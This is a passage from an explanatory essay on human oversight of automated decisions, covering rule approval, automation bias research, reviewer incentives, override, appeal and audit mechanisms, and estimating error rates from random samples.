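A mistake in a rule recurs every time the rule is applied. A bad eyelid threshold misclassifies all drivers with small eyes every day, whereas a tired reviewer may misjudge only some of them. The people who approve a rule also rarely meet those it affects, and they may work for the company that profits from it.

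The two methods work better together. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 alerts are wrong, and hurried reviewers catch a tenth of the mistakes, leaving 3,600 people wrongly suspended. Now suppose that refining the rule halves the false alerts to 2,000, so 8,000 alerts remain. The company sends only the most serious tenth to its reviewers, who have more than ten minutes for each of the 800 cases. If 200 of those cases are wrong and the reviewers catch 60% of them, 80 serious errors remain, compared with 360 before, and the total number of wrongful interventions falls to 1,880.

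These figures are invented, and the plan works only if the other 7,200 alerts lead to something mild, such as a warning or a short rest instead of a suspension. Under Article 10(5), a platform would still need a person to approve any restriction on a worker's account, however short. This requirement is a sensible precaution against companies that would call every suspension mild, but when a restriction depends only on a count of hours worked, it takes reviewers' time away from people who could lose their jobs.

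The directive also imposes duties concerning the rules the software applies. Platforms must tell workers the grounds for restricting accounts, consult the representatives of those who are employees before substantial changes to the software, and evaluate the effects of the software's decisions at least every two years. Wray reports that the Commission's experts suggest examining a representative sample. Workers' representatives may bring in an expert, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country. However, the representatives have only a right to be consulted, so the platform can go ahead despite their objections.

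Approval of a rule is also only as good as the control over later changes to it. ICE, for example, edited its program without announcing the changes. A company that relies on advance approval should therefore require new approval for any change to a threshold, a data source or the list of possible outcomes before the change affects anyone.

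## Review, appeal and override

Even a carefully approved rule will sometimes stop the wrong person, and most laws rely on a human to notice the mistake. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) questions whether this works. Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others left the final decision to a human's discretion, and seven required the human's involvement to be "meaningful".

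Green argues first that people are bad at telling an algorithm's good outputs from its bad ones. Police in London who checked matches from a live face recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. Explanations don't reliably help, because they can make people trust wrong outputs more.

A check that doesn't work does harm, because it reassures lawmakers that a poor tool is safe to use and provides someone junior to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false face match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. But the chief had chosen to use the system, and he admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

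Green wants agencies to justify a tool in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed human check works, and to get public approval. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using a tool that nobody would trust without frequent overrides. Newer experiments suggest that he is too pessimistic about reviewers in some settings, but his advice is still sound.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. A reviewer with this bias may confirm a false alert, or may overlook a danger because no alert appeared.

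Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people correct such outputs. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted the errors. After three opening tables, each worker saw four wrong figures and three right ones in random order.

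Workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the rules of the task. They also overturned correct answers, and 79% misjudged one figure that was right for a technical reason few of them knew.

Half of the workers had to correct any figure they rejected. This small extra effort made them reject fewer figures and accept more wrong ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, though it was only 75 pence. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

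Professionals might do better than online workers, who have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no such bias in four others. The bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job.

Even experts don't always catch a system's mistakes, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

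The result was much better in a randomised trial of a lung pathology model. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and that in only 12 of those did a pathologist do worse by adopting its mistake. Neither experiment shows how often experts follow bad advice in general.

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling good advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied American judges who had an algorithm's recommendation when deciding on bail. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random. The number of overrides therefore can't show whether a reviewer makes good decisions.

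### Four minutes a case

A heavy workload can leave reviewers little time for each case. In Los Angeles, when a company that has bought old debts sues someone who doesn't respond, it can ask the court for a default judgment, which means winning without a contest. Court lawyers must first check more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these lawyers have about four minutes per case.

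The researchers found that six of 92 randomly sampled requests had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt that was too old. The court had granted all 92. The court is independent of the debt buyers and has full power to refuse their requests, but neither safeguard helps much if nobody has time to read the files.

Worledge and colleagues then gave 66 law students similar cases, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. The half who worked without AI rejected eight of the 11 cases that had a defect of this serious kind, and wrongly rejected 18% of the valid ones. The other half had an AI assistant that cited the passages behind each recommendation. They rejected nine of the 11, wrongly rejected 9% of the valid cases, and spent about a quarter less time on each requirement.

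The difference between eight and nine cases could easily be due to chance, but the students' overall gain in accuracy was statistically significant. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but followed some. The citations probably helped, since checking a quoted date is quicker than searching 55 pages for it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* makes the related point that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check.

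Time pressure may also make mistakes worse without making them more common. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. A time limit did not raise that figure, but people under time pressure moved closer to the software's wrong answers. The experiment had too few cases of bias to rule out that time pressure affects how often it occurs.

### The mistake that gets a reviewer fired

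A reviewer may end up in the newspapers for releasing someone dangerous but will seldom hear about a harmless person they left blocked. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), warns that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants, which is what this fear would produce.

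Unequal blame can greatly distort a review. Suppose a company treats a missed danger as four times as bad as a wrongful block, so it blocks anyone whose probability of being dangerous is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If its reviewer expects 50 times as much trouble for releasing a dangerous person as for blocking a harmless one, her own threshold is 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. She will keep blocking everyone whose probability is between 2% and 20%, although the company's rule would let them go.

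Managers could judge a reviewer on whether her reasons were sound when she gave them, and count both the alerts she wrongly upholds and those she wrongly overrides. Telling her to be braver won't change her decisions. They could also add cases with known answers to her queue. If she catches 12 out of 40 false alerts, they can measure her work without relying on whether anyone complained or was later hurt.

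### When a second look helps

The best evidence against Green's first step comes from a randomised trial in child protection in the United States. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) covers 4,681 cases in one county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of entering foster care. The workers didn't have to look at the score or follow it.

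Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, and the teams did not investigate more families overall. They also did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that having the score left them free to consider recent changes at home, which the algorithm had no data on.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because letting it decide alone was legally and practically impossible. The trial also concerned decisions to investigate, which are milder than closing an account or detaining someone.

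Extra information can't be the whole explanation, because bail judges also have information about defendants that an algorithm lacks. The social workers had other advantages. They had full authority to decide, they understood what went into the score, and they discussed each family as a group, so anyone who doubted the score had to convince colleagues, who could correct mistakes. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of similar discussions to show that caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. This is a concern for safety systems because they usually act on people with extreme scores.

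*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers should train on cases in which the software is known to be wrong, and that overriding it should not hurt their careers when managers count how many cases they finish. A courier platform that wanted its reviews to work would therefore give reviewers permission and enough time to phone the courier, and let them reopen the account without asking a superior.

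Even a good reviewer cannot detect some faults. In a European Commission experiment, 1,411 professionals in hiring and banking were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, so a person who sees one application at a time may have no way to notice it.

### Override, appeal and audit

People use "human oversight" for three mechanisms that repair different things.

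| Mechanism | Who starts it | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override during the intervention | The person affected, or someone on duty | Harm that hasn't happened yet | A faulty rule, or losses already suffered |
| Appeal afterwards | The person affected | One wrongful decision, and some of the loss | Mistakes that nobody reports |
| Audit of the whole system | The operator or an outside body | A bad threshold, sensor or rule | Past harm, unless someone reopens the cases it finds |

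An emergency release for a locked-out driver is an override. A driver whose car won't start as a wildfire approaches can't wait for an appeal or a later audit. The release has to work without a phone signal and be simple enough to use in a panic. If the car records each release, someone can check afterwards whether there was a fire.

The person affected shouldn't always control the release. If an automated door confines someone who may be violent, a member of staff outside should be able to open it. An override must also reach everyone acting on the original signal. In Baltimore County, a school alert was cancelled, but the cancellation didn't reach everyone acting on it.

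Appeals work more slowly and place the burden on people who have already been harmed. Green points out that many won't know how to ask for a review or have the means to do it. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over a debt respond, although losing can cost them part of their wages. A wrongly suspended courier might be unable to follow an appeal form in his second language.

### An audit of 10,000 interventions

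If a platform carries out 10,000 interventions in a year and people appeal 4% of them, reviewers will hear 400 appeals. If they uphold half, the platform will have identified 200 wrongful interventions, or 2% of the total.

This figure is a minimum estimate of the error rate. It would be the true rate only if all 9,600 interventions that nobody appealed were justified and reviewers were right to reject the other 200 appeals. If the interventions without an appeal were wrong as often as those with one, the rate would be 50%. Even the minimum would be too high if reviewers reversed some interventions only because of a fault in procedure, as happened in many of the Australian reversals.

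To find the true rate, the platform could draw 400 of the 10,000 interventions at random and investigate each one as thoroughly as an appeal. This would be no more work than the appeals were. If 60 of the 400 turned out to be wrongful, the estimated rate would be 15%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.035

The true rate would then probably lie between 11.5% and 18.5%, so the platform would have wrongly stopped between 1,150 and 1,850 people. The best estimate is 1,500, of whom appeals had identified only 200. If the sample had instead contained eight wrongful interventions, the estimate would match the 2% floor and the true rate would probably be below 4%. The manager's figure would then have been about right, but nobody could have established that from the appeals alone.

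The investigators should not see the system's score, or automation bias will affect the audit too. The sample may also be too small to show how the system affects a minority. If 5% of the drivers have eyes that the camera tends to misread, the sample will include only about 20 of them. Six wrongful interventions among those 20 would give a rate of 30%, but the true rate could be from about 12% to 54%. An auditor who suspects a problem should therefore draw extra cases from that group.

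Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. People appealed about 3.5% of the bans, and 11% of the appeals succeeded. Reversals made up 0.4% of all bans, which is a minimum for the share that were mistaken. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024, so 4% of appeals succeeded and the minimum was 0.14%.

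The rise could mean that Anthropic now bans more people by mistake, or that its reviewers are now more willing to admit mistakes. Some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period. Many of the 11 million accounts without an appeal may belong to spammers who opened new ones, but the published counts don't show this. Outsiders would learn more about Anthropic's error rate from a published investigation of 400 randomly chosen bans than from the 398,000 appeals.

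### The people nobody flagged

Appeals reveal only false positives. A driver who nodded off without setting off the alarm has no intervention to appeal, and the people he endangered may never know. If a company adjusts its alarm threshold only in response to appeals, each successful appeal is a reason to raise the threshold, and the company won't learn that it is too high, at least until someone gets hurt.

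Estimating false negatives requires a random sample of people the system left alone. A haulage firm with a million unflagged shifts could have an analyst watch video from 1,000 of them. If the driver fell asleep in three, the estimate is 3,000 missed cases, though the true number could be anywhere from about 600 to 8,700. If the analyst found none, there could still be up to about 3,000. Because the danger is rare, the firm would do better to draw many of the 1,000 shifts from those that scored just below the threshold, then weight each shift to correct for the oversampling.

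*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated human review of payment errors in American food aid. When the software flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, checking only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the study's target. Adding ordinary review, which also covers unflagged cases, raised that number to 25. Oversight thus depends not only on the number of reviewers but also, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) observes, on which outputs reach them.

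Sampling unflagged cases is harder for systems that forecast violence. A reviewer can see on video that a driver was asleep, but she would have to wait months to learn whether an unflagged person attacked anyone. For a chatbot, she would also have to read the private conversations of people who had given no cause for suspicion. Removing names would reduce the intrusion, but she could hardly ignore a planned attack if she found one, so the audit would also become a search for threats. A company might reasonably keep the samples small and ask users for permission first.

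### Who should do the reviewing

The operator is usually the quickest reviewer and already has the data. It also has a reason to protect its own rule, and its staff may share the assumptions that caused the mistake. For example, Anthropic says that users it has banned can still log in to fill out an appeal form, and that its own safeguards team looks into the case.

A regulator is better placed to audit a system than to hear each complaint. It can compare companies and demand the records of people who never appealed. It should also draw the random sample itself, because an operator that chose its own cases could pick the easy ones. A court can compel an unwilling operator to act, and containment requires that power. But courts are slow and expensive, and the default judgments in Los Angeles show that a judge's approval is a weak safeguard when only one side appears.

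A panel with worker representatives would know things that none of these bodies do, such as which warehouse always keeps couriers waiting. Workers might also trust it enough to appeal. But a dispute between a platform and its drivers also affects passengers and cyclists, whom neither side represents. A panel on safety interventions should therefore include at least one member who speaks for the people at risk.

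Different bodies can handle successive stages of review. If a driver is suspended, the platform operator could review the case within two days, as the first and cheapest step. The driver could then appeal to a joint panel with the power to reopen the account, and go to court if the platform ignored the panel. The Platform Work Directive already gives many such workers a right to a written reply, but the platform writes that reply itself.

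### When nobody gets round to it

A right to review is worth little if the queue keeps growing. If a platform suspends 500 drivers a day and its reviewers can handle 400 cases a day, after 28 days 2,800 people are waiting and a newly suspended driver waits a week for review. The delay costs the platform almost nothing, so it has little reason to hire more reviewers.

If suspensions expired automatically after seven days, each one would end unless a person had reviewed it and given reasons for extending it. An unreviewed suspension would then amount to enforced rest rather than removal from a role. The platform would have to employ more reviewers, suspend fewer people, or accept that about 100 drivers a day return without a review.

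Some of those 100 drivers will be dangerous, but the platform can limit the risk by reviewing the most serious accusations first, so that only the mildest cases expire. The platform might also extend every suspension with one click, so an extension should count only if it gives reasons specific to that driver. The time limit should be much shorter where the person loses more. A week is tolerable for a suspended account, but an unreviewed detention should end within hours.

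Compensation deals with the loss that remains. If each of the 1,500 people in the audit example lost $300, their total loss was $450,000. A platform that compensates only the 200 who won an appeal pays $60,000, less than a seventh of the total, so it will tend to intervene too readily. To cover the full loss, it could pay everyone the audit identifies and put the estimated remainder into a fund for workers. Or it could pay $45 for every intervention, which would also total $450,000 and wouldn't require anyone to prove anything. Flat payments are reasonable when drivers are stopped for tiredness, but few people would want them to go to workers who were correctly removed for theft.

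Compensation can also make reviews worse. If each reversal costs the platform $300, its own reviewers may reject good appeals, which is another reason to let someone outside the company decide. If the platform pays for wrongful interventions but not for crashes it failed to prevent, it may raise its threshold so far that tired drivers keep driving. To avoid this, it needs to bear some of the cost of both mistakes.
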